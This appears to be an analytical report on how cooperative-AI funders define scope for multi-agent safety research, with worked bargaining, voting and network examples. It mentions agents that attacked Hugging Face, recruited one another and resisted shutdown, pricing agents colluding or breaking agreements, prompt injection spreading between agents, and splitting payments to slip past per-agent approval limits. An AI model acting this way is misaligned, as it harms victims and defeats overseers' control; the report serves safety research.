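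Preventing conflict between AI systems was probably a large part of the motive. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists reducing existential risks from conflict among the funder's current aims and gives cooperative AI as an example of how to do so. The funder has also given money to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a cosmic scale. The center believes that some of the largest such risks come from agents that cause suffering deliberately, and that making AI systems more cooperative is one of the most promising ways to reduce them.

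Jesse Clifton set out the group's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Clifton is now one of its trustees and a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. The funder's present aims and staff suggest why it acted in 2021 but don't prove it.

Clifton examines how AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, or people using them, might destroy value by fighting or carrying out threats. In one example, two countries dispute a territory and agree on how likely each is to win a war. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each country, the first would win with probability 0.6, and each would lose 3 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 to the first country and 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1 to the second. If they instead let a simulation they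 both trust pick the winner with the same odds, the first can expect 6 and the second 4.

After the draw, the losing country gets nothing if it keeps its word but still expects 3 or 1 from a war, so it has a reason to fight. The countries may also disagree about the odds, because each gains by overstating its strength. Clifton considers these two problems, commitment and private information, the most plausible explanations of why rational parties go to war.

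Alignment would not solve either of them. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, builds on Clifton's agenda and draws an analogy with the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments would both have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to causing one. Torges argues that being more intelligent might not have saved them either. Two agents can each have a reasonable idea of a fair division and still disagree, as Ruth's and Omar's assistants could over the morning and the afternoon. If they then bargain over which idea of fairness to use, each candidate favours one side, so they face the same disagreement again.

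People differ in this way too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Torges cites research in which average offers from Western students usually fell between 42 and 48 per cent, while averages in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Separately trained AI systems from different companies might differ as much. Torges offers this as an analogy and the accompanying models as illustrations, so the argument makes such a failure believable but does not show how likely it is.

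### Three rules about scope

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*, a call for proposals that closed in January 2025, defines the problems the foundation wants to fund. They typically involve "multiple artificial agents, or multiple human agents and at least one artificial agent". Three notes narrow this definition, and the foundation gives a reason for only one of them.

That note concerns fully cooperative settings, in which all the agents have the same goal. The foundation is much less likely to give such work a high score for impact, because it believes the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives. It gives no evidence for this in the note, but its research director, Lewis Hammond, and his colleagues also expect conflict to outlast miscoordination as AI systems improve. A study of two common-good cars that both end up on the beachfront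 could still get a grant, but it would start at a disadvantage.

In its second note, on alignment, the foundation says it will "generally not consider work on aligning one artificial agent to one principal (a human)", though it concedes that this problem "technically does consist of two agents". It doesn't explain why it excludes such work.

The reason for marking down fully cooperative settings can't explain this exclusion. Ruth and a perfectly aligned assistant share a goal, but people do alignment research because the assistant might not share it. A misaligned assistant's objectives differ from Ruth's, and the foundation expects the most important failures when objectives differ. Two other explanations are more plausible, though both are inferences. The foundation may accept the idea from Dafoe and colleagues that Ruth's wishes take priority over her assistant's, so the two have nothing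 to bargain about. Or it may be leaving alignment to other funders, such as the Alignment Project.

If the foundation excludes alignment work because other funding is available, the rule is broader than necessary. The foundation already asks whether each proposed project would happen without its grant, so it could reject well-funded alignment projects one at a time. A general rule saves applicants and reviewers effort, but it also turns away alignment work that no company would pay for. The word "generally" in the rule leaves some room for exceptions. The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, a list for a later call in 2026, is stricter about single-agent safety.

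According to the third note, the field does not necessarily include helping people cooperate to build AI. The foundation sums this up as "AI for cooperation", not "cooperation for AI". For example, a tool that helps a city's residents agree on a budget would be AI for cooperation, while a study of how to get rival developers to agree on safety standards would be cooperation for AI. The foundation again gives no reason, but it may want to keep its money for research on AI systems and leave relations between companies to people who work on policy.

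The foundation's grant rules probably exclude part of what Torges recommends. Torges wants developers to coordinate before they deploy their systems, because they have less to argue about while they don't know which side a particular bargaining rule would favour. They could make their systems bargain in compatible ways, or build one system together. Research on compatible bargaining methods fits the rules, but research on how to bring the developers to an agreement probably doesn't, even though its purpose would be to prevent conflict between AI systems.

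Applied to the four combinations of agents and principals, the definition and the first two notes give roughly the following result.

| | One principal | Several principals |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Usually out of scope | In scope |
| Several agents | In scope, with a lower score if the agents share one goal | In scope |

Only one cell is out of scope, so the rule doesn't exclude everything that people call alignment. But in an earlier call, poor fit was the Cooperative AI Foundation's most common reason for rejecting a proposal, even though it had tried to keep its scope "as wide as possible".

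### Eight areas and the tests of neglect and scale

In 2025 a proposal also had to match at least one of eight research areas. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice to the university's researchers, lists the areas and marks two as high priority. The questions in the second column are illustrative and don't come from the foundation.

| Research area | A question of this kind |
|---|---|
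| Understanding and evaluating cooperation-relevant capabilities (high priority) | Can an agent work out what another agent wants? |
| Understanding and evaluating cooperation-relevant propensities (high priority) | Does an agent keep a promise when breaking it would pay? |
| Incentivizing cooperation among AI agents | Would a deposit stop agents from overfishing? |
| AI for facilitating human cooperation | Can an AI mediator help neighbours agree on a plan? |
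| Collusion | When do pricing agents keep prices high? |
| Monitoring and controlling dynamic networks of agents and emergent properties | Can anyone tell when hundreds of agents start to organise? |
| Information asymmetries and transparency | How much of each other's code should agents see? |
| Multi-agent security | Can one compromised agent corrupt the rest? |

Capabilities are what agents can do, and propensities are what they tend to do. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol could have kept its agreement on the price of drinks, but it undercut the others by a cent. The area on collusion covers cooperation that the foundation would like to prevent, so the foundation's field is wider than getting agents to cooperate more.

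The foundation applies further tests to proposals within scope, including whether the work is neglected. It wants to avoid funding work that would probably happen soon without its help. It admits this is often hard to judge, but says it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, which can attract other money.

The foundation also wants projects to have a clear path to benefits on a very large scale. Its examples include tools for collective decisions that could serve vast populations and research on avoiding the most severe conflicts involving AI. It gives coordination between autonomous vehicles as an example of work that is too narrow. A project to get self-driving cars off a crowded autobahn would therefore do badly, although Hammond and his co-authors could use the same cars to illustrate a general theory. The foundation also places less value on theoretical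 analyses that are unlikely to apply to real advanced systems because their assumptions are too restrictive.

On its website, the foundation describes a concern with "differential progress." It prefers research that improves welfare in many settings over research that is equally useful for deception or coercion, because an agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. It has also funded research on these harms, and reports giving Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor in 2025 to develop ways of measuring how well AI systems can coerce others.

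Up to the 2025 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000. The first major grant was one of the largest, $500,000 for Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. The laboratory develops decision theory and game theory suited to advanced AI agents. The foundation's *Announcements* reported that the Center for Emerging Risk Research would give the laboratory another $3 million directly.

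### Grants near the boundary

The Cooperative AI Foundation made most of its published grants before it wrote the 2025 call, but it already used the same definition of a multi-agent problem. Some projects fit that definition easily, such as a 2023 contest to which the foundation gave $134,175. The contest was based on Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments for testing groups of learning agents. Contestants built agents that had to deal with unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive situations, where they might need to bargain or enforce an agreement. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. The grant went to Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had earlier helped devise the assistance game. That work falls outside the foundation's scope, but this didn't prevent him from getting a grant for a project that fit.

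Another easy case is a grant of $293,574 to Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington to study how self-interested agents develop norms for sharing resources. The work includes building test environments such as GovSim, the fishing simulation. The agents' interests conflict there even if they all run on the same model.

A $450,000 project by Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine is closer to the excluded case. They set out to build a benchmark for how language models negotiate, deceive and reason about others in conversation with people. One model could be talking to one person, as with Ruth and her assistant. But a person negotiating with the model is in Omar's position, because the model doesn't work for them and their interests may conflict with its task. The alignment rule excludes the relationship between a machine and its principal, so counting the participants can't settle whether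 a project is in scope.

Mia Taylor's project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which received £74,344 from the foundation, looks even more like alignment. Taylor studies how AI agents acquire unintended goals, and in particular whether examples of a goal in a model's training data make the model more likely to adopt that goal during later reinforcement learning. Such an experiment could involve a single model, but the goals concern other agents. One of them is spite, the wish to see others do badly, which could turn a negotiation into a destructive conflict. A similar study of how a model comes to flatter its user would use much the same methods but would probably fall outside the rules.

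The foundation has treated interpretability similarly. According to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), one of the students it supports will study the computational circuits that let agents coordinate in secret. Researchers usually look for circuits inside one model at a time, but secret coordination involves at least two agents.

In one example of AI for cooperation, the foundation gave $213,707 to Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard to develop AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises. Her team plans to use learning agents to find ways of forming coalitions, and language models to extract the important facts from case files. It will test the results with frontline negotiators. The AI here may be just one adviser, and the parties with conflicting aims are people.

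### Aligning one system with many people

Ariel Procaccia of Harvard received $233,264 for a project on aligning AI systems with a group of people. The foundation describes the project as value alignment in its summary, so it does not object to all alignment work. The 2025 definition covers this case, which involves one machine and several people who want different things.

The project draws on social choice theory, which includes the study of voting. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies this theory to machines that act over time. It describes the machine's environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what happens next. A policy specifies what the machine does in every situation and may include some randomness. Everyone shares the environment, but each person has their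 own rewards and therefore their own favourite policy.

An obvious method is to add up everyone's rewards and choose the policy with the highest total. Suppose again that Ruth and Omar share an assistant that can book their meeting at three different times.

| | Morning | Noon | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's value | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Omar's value | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
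| Total after tripling Omar's values | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Noon scores higher on the first total, and the afternoon scores higher on the second. Tripling Omar's values would not change anything he does on his own, so an assistant that learns by watching him can't tell which total is right. Even if neither person lies, the observations don't contain a common scale for comparing one person's rewards with another's.

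Procaccia's project also set out to study Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values instead of adding them as the first method does. Tripling Omar's values then doesn't change the choice. But adding 10 to each of Ruth's values moves the winner from noon to the afternoon, Omar's favourite, even though it also leaves her own choices unchanged. Alamdari and colleagues consider this sensitivity a shortcoming of the method and turn to voting.

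Votes depend only on the order in which each person ranks the options. In a Borda count with three options, a voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. Using only the order solves the problem of scale, but here each time option gets 2 points in total, so the vote is a tie. Ranking policies also soon becomes impractical, because a machine that can face 30 situations, with two possible actions in each, has more than a billion policies even without randomness.

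To avoid the counting, Alamdari and colleagues measure volumes. They represent each policy as a point that records how often the machine will be in each situation and take each action. All the possible points together form a solid with flat sides, called a polytope. The expected reward of policy π for person *i* is

*Jᵢ*(π) = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) *Rᵢ*(*s*, *a*)

where *d*(*s*, *a*) is how often the machine takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *Rᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the reward that person *i* gets from it. A policy's rank for that person is the share of the polytope's volume that holds policies they like less.

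For Ruth and Omar's assistant, the polytope is a triangle. Its corners are the policies of always booking the morning, always noon and always the afternoon, and the other points are mixtures, such as tossing a coin to choose between two times. Always booking noon is better than two-thirds of the triangle for both Ruth and Omar. Always booking the morning is better than every other policy for Ruth but better than none for Omar. Adding Ruth's and Omar's shares gives noon 1⅓ and each of the other times 1, and no mixture scores higher than noon. Tripling Omar's values doesn't change these shares.

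Unlike an ordinary ranking, the volumes also reflect how close the middle option comes to a person's best. If Ruth and Omar each valued noon at only 0.1, the method would reject noon and choose a coin toss between morning and afternoon, which each of them would prefer to 70 per cent of all policies.

Volumes also let us apply ideas of fairness. Under a rule called the proportional veto core, any share of the people can veto the same share of the policies. Omar is half of the group, so he can block a policy if he prefers more than half of the triangle to it. He can block always booking the morning, because he prefers the whole triangle to it, but he can't block noon, because he prefers only a third of the triangle to it. Quantile fairness guarantees everyone a minimum rank and makes that minimum as high as possible. The answer is again noon, which has a rank of two-thirds for both people.

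Alamdari and colleagues found quantile fairness the most appealing of the rules they tested, and they provide an efficient way to compute it. The voting rules are harder to use because some of the calculations are provably intractable in general, though standard optimisation software gives practical solutions.

They assume the machine has learned everyone's rewards accurately, so they still have the problem Fickinger and colleagues found with dishonest principals. Suppose Ruth acts as if noon were worth 0.3 to her instead of 0.4. The best policy by quantile fairness then books the morning about 7 per cent of the time and noon otherwise. Her true average payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.415, and Omar's falls.

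### The wording for 2027

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, open until 20 December 2026, repeats all three notes from the research grant rules almost word for word. It still generally excludes work on aligning one artificial agent with one human, and the foundation still gives a reason only for marking down fully cooperative settings.

However, the Cooperative AI Foundation has shortened the definition above those notes since its previous grant round, which closed in November 2025. Under the new definition, multi-agent problems typically include "multiple AI agents". The foundation removed the alternative of several humans with at least one artificial agent.

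Taken literally, the new wording makes both a shared assistant for Ruth and Omar and Procaccia's project atypical cases. The foundation hasn't explained the change and may only have wanted a simpler sentence. "Typically" doesn't exclude anything, and the foundation still welcomes strong proposals on any multi-agent or cooperation problem involving AI, including topics not on its list. A student who wanted to continue Procaccia's work could reasonably apply, but would have to argue that it fits, whereas the old definition covered it automatically.

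Less money now depends on whether research fits the foundation's definition. In the previous round, the foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applications. It offered exceptional candidates up to $40,000 a year for living expenses. The new fellowship doesn't cover tuition or living costs. It provides $7,000 a year for computing and conferences, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small grants for equipment. The foundation says it will update its research priorities in 2027, so the shorter definition may not last beyond this round.

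## The ten-million-dollar call of 2026 and its list of exclusions

On 11 June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and four other funders announced up to $10 million for research on what happens when AI agents with different owners interact. The offer is much larger than the foundation's new fellowships and has narrower rules. The first of its ten excluded topics is single-agent safety.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) introduces the partners. Google DeepMind develops AI, and Google.org is Google's charitable arm. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropy that funds unconventional research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds research and development.

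### What the money is for

Applicants could request up to $300,000 for a pilot study or focused investigation, or $300,000 to $1 million for a more ambitious project, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Projects last one or two years. At the maximum grant sizes, the $10 million would pay for 10 large projects or 33 small ones. Universities and non-profits from any country could lead projects, while companies could join projects but not lead them.

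Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has four clusters. Sandboxes and testbeds come first, because the funders think the lack of realistic test environments holds back everything else. They want to see many frontier-model agents use tools, remember past dealings and interact over long periods. Because this is expensive, they suggest substituting smaller models. Researchers would then have to show that the small models misbehave in the same ways as the large ones.

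The cluster on the science of agent networks covers how the traits of single agents combine to produce the behaviour of a population, including whether a group can itself act like an agent, with goals that none of its members has. Work on agent infrastructure would test and strengthen the tools that agents need to deal with strangers, such as proof of identity, reputations and binding commitments. Oversight and control includes ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to the agents that caused it, and stabilise a network, for example by limiting how fast agents can act.

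Most of the selection criteria are ordinary, such as scientific quality, cost and the team's skills. The "philanthropic fit" criterion is close to Critch's argument from neglect, because reviewers consider whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem.

This test is awkward to apply to the infrastructure cluster. The funders want to strengthen existing protocols, because a protocol that everyone already uses is hard to replace. Their example is A2A, which Google introduced in 2025 as a standard for communication between agents. Google has some commercial reason to make A2A secure, so a grant could pay for work that Google would have done anyway. But a flaw in a shared protocol also hurts firms and customers that Google doesn't have to compensate. A proposal about flaws of that kind would better justify philanthropic funding.

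### Ten exclusions and three reasons

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners give three reasons for excluding topics: other channels may already be pursuing them, they may concern individual agents instead of many agents with many principals, or they may fall outside a technical, system-level focus. The partners don't say which reason applies to which topic, so the grouping below is partly guesswork.

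| Likely reason | Topics left out |
|---|---|
| Others are paying for it | Advancing capabilities; developing commercial products |
| It concerns one agent or one principal | Single-agent safety; training for cooperation judged only on individuals or pairs; solutions that need a single deployer |
| It is not technical and system-level | AI for human cooperation; non-technical work; toy systems; standard tools applied unchanged; unequal access to agents |

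Single-agent safety could also go in the first row, since Schmidt Sciences funds it under another programme. Unequal access doesn't fit well in any row. In Anthropic's trading experiment, for example, a seller with the weaker model got a lower price. A technical remedy for that gap would involve many agents and many principals, but the funders call the subject "a distinct agenda" and give no further reason for excluding it.

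The rule against toy systems would exclude much existing research. Sourbut and colleagues' work on two self-driving cars would be excluded unless the researchers had a credible way to extend their results to agents with language, tools and lasting memories. Fish and colleagues used real language models, but only two at a time and in a simple market, so a repeat of their work would be borderline at best. The rule suits funders who want evidence about real deployments, but it makes it harder to measure how far agents fall short of the best possible outcome, which researchers can calculate in a simple game but usually not in a realistic market with thousands of agents.

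Another rule excludes projects that apply a standard tool, such as a reputation system, to AI agents without adapting it. A shopkeeper who cheats customers keeps his bad reputation, but an agent's owner can delete the agent and launch a copy under a new name. If cheating a customer earns $100 and a new identity costs $1, bad reviews won't deter the owner. A fundable proposal would have to address this, for instance by requiring a deposit of more than $100 from each newcomer and returning it after a period of honest trading.

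### Tests on one agent or two

The call excludes single-agent safety, which covers alignment, interpretability, robustness and oversight of individual agents. This also covers defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads. Attacks that spread from one agent to another are in scope, even though they depend partly on how robust each agent is.

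Suppose a hijacked agent sends a harmful message to 10 others, and each has a 12 per cent chance of obeying it. Each hijacked agent then hijacks 1.2 more on average, so the attack can spread through the whole network. If better training lowers the chance to 8 per cent, the average falls to 0.8, and an attack that starts with one agent reaches about five before it dies out. Limiting each agent to five contacts also makes the attack die out, even at 12 per cent, because the average is then 0.6.

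The call could fund the limit on contacts but not the training, although either would stop the attack. The network is still worth studying separately, because someone who tested only one agent might consider a fall from 12 to 8 per cent a modest improvement, without knowing that it kept the attack from spreading widely.

The funders also exclude methods of making individual agents more cooperative if the evaluation "stops at the individual or pairwise level". These methods include training and the written specifications or constitutions that developers give their models. They are central to cooperative AI, but the funders will pay for them only if researchers test them in groups of more than two agents.

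Testing two agents together may miss failures that appear only when there are many. For example, a server might be able to answer 100 requests a second, but answer none if more arrive at once. A developer has trained its agents to be considerate, so an agent whose request fails waits exactly ten seconds before trying again. Two agents never overload the server, so a pairwise test finds nothing wrong. But if 1,000 agents send requests at the same moment, they all fail, wait ten seconds and fail again. Random waits of up to 20 seconds would spread the requests out to about 50 a second, and every agent would get its answer.

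Pairwise tests can also mistake collusion between two sellers' agents for good cooperation, because they leave out the buyers.

### Solutions that need one deployer

The funders rule out solutions that depend on a "privileged overseer or principal who governs and controls all agents". OpenAI used this kind of control to shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face a month after the call opened. Researchers could have applied for money to study how such a group forms, since the agenda includes covert communication and coordinated resistance to shutdown, but not to develop a remedy that works only because one company runs every agent.

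The rule is a bet on the future, since it excludes remedies designed for teams of agents run by a single actor, which the funders write make up most multi-agent systems today. Their reason is that such remedies don't carry over to agents with many owners. A further reason may be that a single owner has the means to look after its own agents. The breach weakens that second argument, because OpenAI had the power to stop its agents for weeks before it used that power effectively, and the victim was another company.

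A platform with limited powers seems acceptable. The agenda invites research on how platforms could vet agents from different owners before admitting them. A marketplace that checks agents' identities doesn't control each agent's goals or read all its private reasoning. The rule doesn't specify exactly when a strong platform becomes a privileged overseer, so reviewers will have to decide.

### Cooperation for its own sake

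Dafoe and colleagues wanted researchers to make agents better at cooperating, but the $10 million call excludes work aimed mainly at increasing "general cooperative capabilities" without a clear safety motivation. Adding a safety analysis afterwards doesn't bring a project into scope if its main product is a system that performs better at some task.

The rule fits the vending-machine tests, where a model better at striking deals could also have been better at running a cartel. It would exclude a project that only raised agents' negotiating scores, but it doesn't exclude every attempt to make agents cooperate. The agenda includes agents designed to keep a population stable where central control is impossible or unwelcome. For example, a project to help fishing agents agree on quotas might qualify if its purpose was to prevent collapse and it tested whether the same skills helped sellers fix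 prices.

The joint call also excludes work on helping people cooperate, which the foundation's 2025 rules allowed. The foundation funded a Harvard project on supporting humanitarian negotiators, for example. That project would not qualify for the joint call, because its main aim is to help people reach agreements, and the call is about the safety of systems made up of AI agents.

The Cooperative AI Foundation is still interested in the subject. In July and August 2026, while the call was open or had just closed, its blog carried posts on AI representatives in public deliberation and on AI for democracy. The exclusion looks like a condition of this partnership rather than a change in the foundation's view of its field.

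The 2025 rules usually excluded only one of the four combinations of agents and principals: one agent with one principal. Several agents with several principals is the only combination that the 2026 call clearly includes. Procaccia's work on aligning one system with many people, which the foundation funded, would probably fall outside the 2026 call, although it is not on the list of exclusions.

### Four invented proposals

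The rules are easier to judge when applied to particular projects. None of these four is real.

| Proposal | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a shopping assistant to ignore instructions hidden in web pages | Out | It protects a single agent |
| Train agents to keep promises, and test them in pairs | Out, unless the researchers add a population test | The evaluation stops at pairs |
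| Build a market of 400 agents with 40 owners, and test collusion detectors on incomplete records | In | It joins a realistic testbed to multi-agent oversight |
| Use debate to find harmful plans spread across several firms' agents | Depends on the design | Oversight of one agent is out, but scalable oversight of many is in |

The debate proposal is hard to place because Schmidt Sciences' call excludes oversight of individual agents but also invites researchers to extend scalable oversight to multi-agent settings. Suppose ten firms use agents to pay invoices, and each firm requires a person to approve any payment above $10,000. If one agent from each firm sends $9,000 to the same fraudster's account one morning, the fraudster receives $90,000 without any agent exceeding its limit.

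Suppose the researchers let two AI systems debate whether a payment is suspicious, with a person as judge. If they hold a separate debate about each agent, they are overseeing individual agents, which is out of scope, and they would probably miss the fraud. They could instead hold one debate about all ten payments, but if this works only because one company runs the ten agents and can read all their records, the rule about single deployers excludes the proposal.

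A debate project qualifies if the agents belong to ten firms, each firm reveals only part of its records, and the researchers test whether a group of agents can defeat the overseer. The agenda specifically mentions respecting trust boundaries between principals. The debate could follow the same rules in every version of the project, so the method alone does not determine whether the project qualifies.

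Even the version that fits the call needs some of the excluded work. A debate that can't expose a false claim about one agent's payment is unlikely to expose a scheme involving ten agents. The researchers might have to spend their first six months improving ordinary debate, and reviewers would have to decide how much of that work to fund. Reviewers could reasonably ask applicants to start from a method that already works on single agents.

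### General intelligence in pieces

The funders name three papers that inspired the call. Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks came from the foundation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) came from Google DeepMind and is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task that people routinely do. Most safety methods assume that AGI will arrive as one system from one developer. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself.

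They give the example of a financial report. Agent A takes the request and sends agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A writes up the result. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. With enough specialists and a good way of finding them, a network might handle most kinds of human work.

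Tomašev and colleagues expect the world to move in this direction because using the most powerful model for every small job wastes money. Shared protocols also make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. Such a network could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, since there would be no single model to test. The researchers suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

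Part of their evidence is out of date. They cite a finding that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks, where the time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. As single models get better at long tasks, there is less need to combine specialists to get general ability. The argument from cost is less affected, because customers may still choose a cheaper specialist over a stronger model.

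The patchwork hypothesis also doesn't require several principals, since agents A to D could all belong to one bank. Tomašev and colleagues accept that someone might build such a system on purpose, but say the developers could then add safeguards. They therefore think it is more important to study networks that form without a plan, which helps to explain why the funders focus on agents with different owners.

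The proposed defence has four layers: market design, baseline safety for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. No layer has to be perfect if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose each misses one harmful action in 10. If their failures are independent, all four miss the same action only once in 10,000 cases. If they all miss the same actions, one in 10 still gets through. This could happen if the monitors ran on the same model as the agents, as was partly the case in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

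The $10 million call largely excludes the second of the four layers, baseline safety for each agent. Tomašev and colleagues say that people should protect each agent as well as the network, but they describe network safety as closer to governance than to aligning a single agent. Their paper therefore supports dividing the work between funders, but not the idea that a network could be safe without safe agents.

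For market design, they build on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which describes "sandbox economies" where agents trade with one another. Activity in an impermeable sandbox cannot affect the human economy, while a permeable sandbox lets some transactions cross the boundary. If the boundary is completely open, the agents are taking part in the existing economy. The paper suggests that riskier sectors may need to test agents in an impermeable sandbox first.

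Tomašev and colleagues want people to verify agents' outputs, including financial transactions, before they affect the outside world. That would be hard at scale. If a million transactions a day each took one minute to check, the work would occupy about 2,100 people on eight-hour shifts. The design also requires someone with authority over the boundary between the agents and the outside world. If that operator controlled all the agents inside, the design would conflict with the call's rule against privileged overseers. It could avoid this conflict if the operator controlled only the rules of trade.

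### Contracts without a referee

ARIA approaches the problem through security. Its Scaling Trust programme is based on the idea that agents should be able to make secure contracts at scale without an intermediary. This fits the exclusion of solutions that need a single deployer, since agents that can check one another's promises need an overseer less.

Scaling Trust has nearly £50 million, several times the joint call's budget. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, one track pays for open-source tools and another for fundamental theory. Teams will test integrated tools and agents against hostile opponents in a competition called the Arena. The programme was still accepting applications in October 2026, with new grants every quarter.

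Among the seven active tooling projects is a centre for cryptographic trust infrastructure, led by Martin Kleppmann of the University of Cambridge and Martin Pompéry of the SINE Foundation. Tariq Elahi at the University of Edinburgh is working on a system for reasoning about the security of new multi-agent protocols. Samuele Marro is trying to automate the design of such protocols in a project called Dovetail. A team under Amanda Prorok at Cambridge is embedding watermarks in robots' movements, which could help others verify what is controlling a robot.

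These projects mostly concern whether agents can trust each other, and much less what they should agree on. With better proof of identity, Ruth's assistant could be sure it was dealing with Omar's, and a secure contract could hold both to their agreement. Neither tool would help them choose between meeting in the morning and the afternoon. Two sellers could also use a secure contract to fix prices, so the joint call's inclusion of collusion detection is a useful addition to ARIA's work.

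One of the two theory teams is studying "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof along with each answer. The proofs could help a model's own principal supervise it, which would be single-agent oversight. They could also let Omar's assistant rely on a calculation by Ruth's assistant without trusting Ruth or her software. ARIA funds the method for this second use, as a way to build trust between parties.

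### Alignment money from the same funder

Schmidt Sciences runs one of these "other channels" itself. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out its agenda, with misalignment as the "unifying lens". Researchers could apply to study why models learn goals that their developers did not intend, and how to measure and prevent this. The agenda also covers supervising systems more capable than their overseers, including through debate. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* gives the application deadline as 17 May, 25 days before the multi-agent call opened.

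The grants could also be larger. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in the lower tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the upper tier, and said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the upper tier. A single $5 million grant would equal half of the multi-agent fund. Schmidt Sciences therefore does not object to alignment research in general, and the multi-agent call adds to its support for that research instead of replacing it.

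The two programmes overlap. The Schmidt Sciences agenda on trustworthy AI has a part on multi-agent risks, including collusion, failures that spread between systems, and tools for trusted interaction. One of its questions is when interaction worsens an individual agent's misalignment and when it lessens it. This would be worth asking about the Hugging Face breach, where some agents recruited others and a few held them back. A researcher could study it under either programme, though a proposal for the multi-agent call would have to involve several principals.

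Some work also fits neither programme. The trustworthy AI agenda excludes projects devoted only to interpretability, for which Schmidt Sciences has a separate pilot programme. It also excludes safeguards such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and searches for jailbreaks that have no link to the basic science of robustness. A filter that removes hidden instructions from web pages would therefore be ineligible for both programmes. That may do little harm, since companies that sell shopping assistants have good reason to pay for one. Research into why models follow such instructions would have a better chance under the trustworthy AI agenda.

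### A funder that joins the two

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI safety, puts cooperation and alignment in the same call. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, open until 31 October 2026, has a section called "Supercollaboration and decentralized alignment". There the institute invites proposals for protocols that help large groups of people and AI systems work together, and for ways to align powerful AI without a central authority, such as having agents monitor one another. It says the best proposals will show how the two kinds of work reinforce each other.

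One idea the call invites researchers to develop comes from Critch. Agents could agree on boundaries they will all respect, instead of combining everyone's preferences into one goal. Ruth's and Omar's assistants might agree never to read each other's private messages or book anything before nine. Each person would have some protection if talks failed, and nobody would need to compare the strength of Ruth's wishes with Omar's. But both the morning and the afternoon lie within those boundaries, so the assistants would still have to choose between them.

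Foresight Institute also welcomes tools that use AI to improve collective decisions among people, a category the $10 million call excludes. Foresight's grants are much smaller, typically $30,000 to $100,000, and it strongly prefers applicants who will work in person at one of its research sites. A small team with a combined project on debate and bargaining could apply to Foresight without deciding whether the project was alignment or cooperative AI.

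Foresight Institute was interested in both subjects before the $10 million call. Its earlier *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security covered preventing collusion, agents that negotiate deals to everyone's benefit, and AI for group decisions. One past grant paid for a method of detecting collusion from limited observations of agents' behavior, and another paid for game environments meant to support research on both safety and capabilities. The partners in the $10 million call would want a project like the second to put safety first.

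A broad call saves applicants from arguing about categories, but it tells them less about what research the funder lacks. The partners' narrow rules direct scarce money to research on agents with many owners. The rules can be this narrow partly because Schmidt Sciences also runs an alignment programme. In 2026, however, that programme had already closed, so researchers whose work was rejected as single-agent safety could not apply there instead.

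### No awards yet

The partners expected to tell applicants their decisions in autumn 2026. By 7 October the Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced any awards on its blog, where the latest post was from 9 September. The projects on ARIA's website belong to its own programme, so they don't show how reviewers have applied the joint rules.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners will consider applications together, but whichever of them funds a project may add its own conditions. The awards may therefore reflect five sets of priorities rather than one. If Schmidt Sciences funded a debate project, for example, that would be weak evidence that the foundation had relaxed its own rule on alignment.

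Applications closed on 8 August, before the METR and Redwood researchers published their account of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. Applicants therefore had to design their projects without the account's evidence on how the agents organised, recruited one another and sometimes refused.
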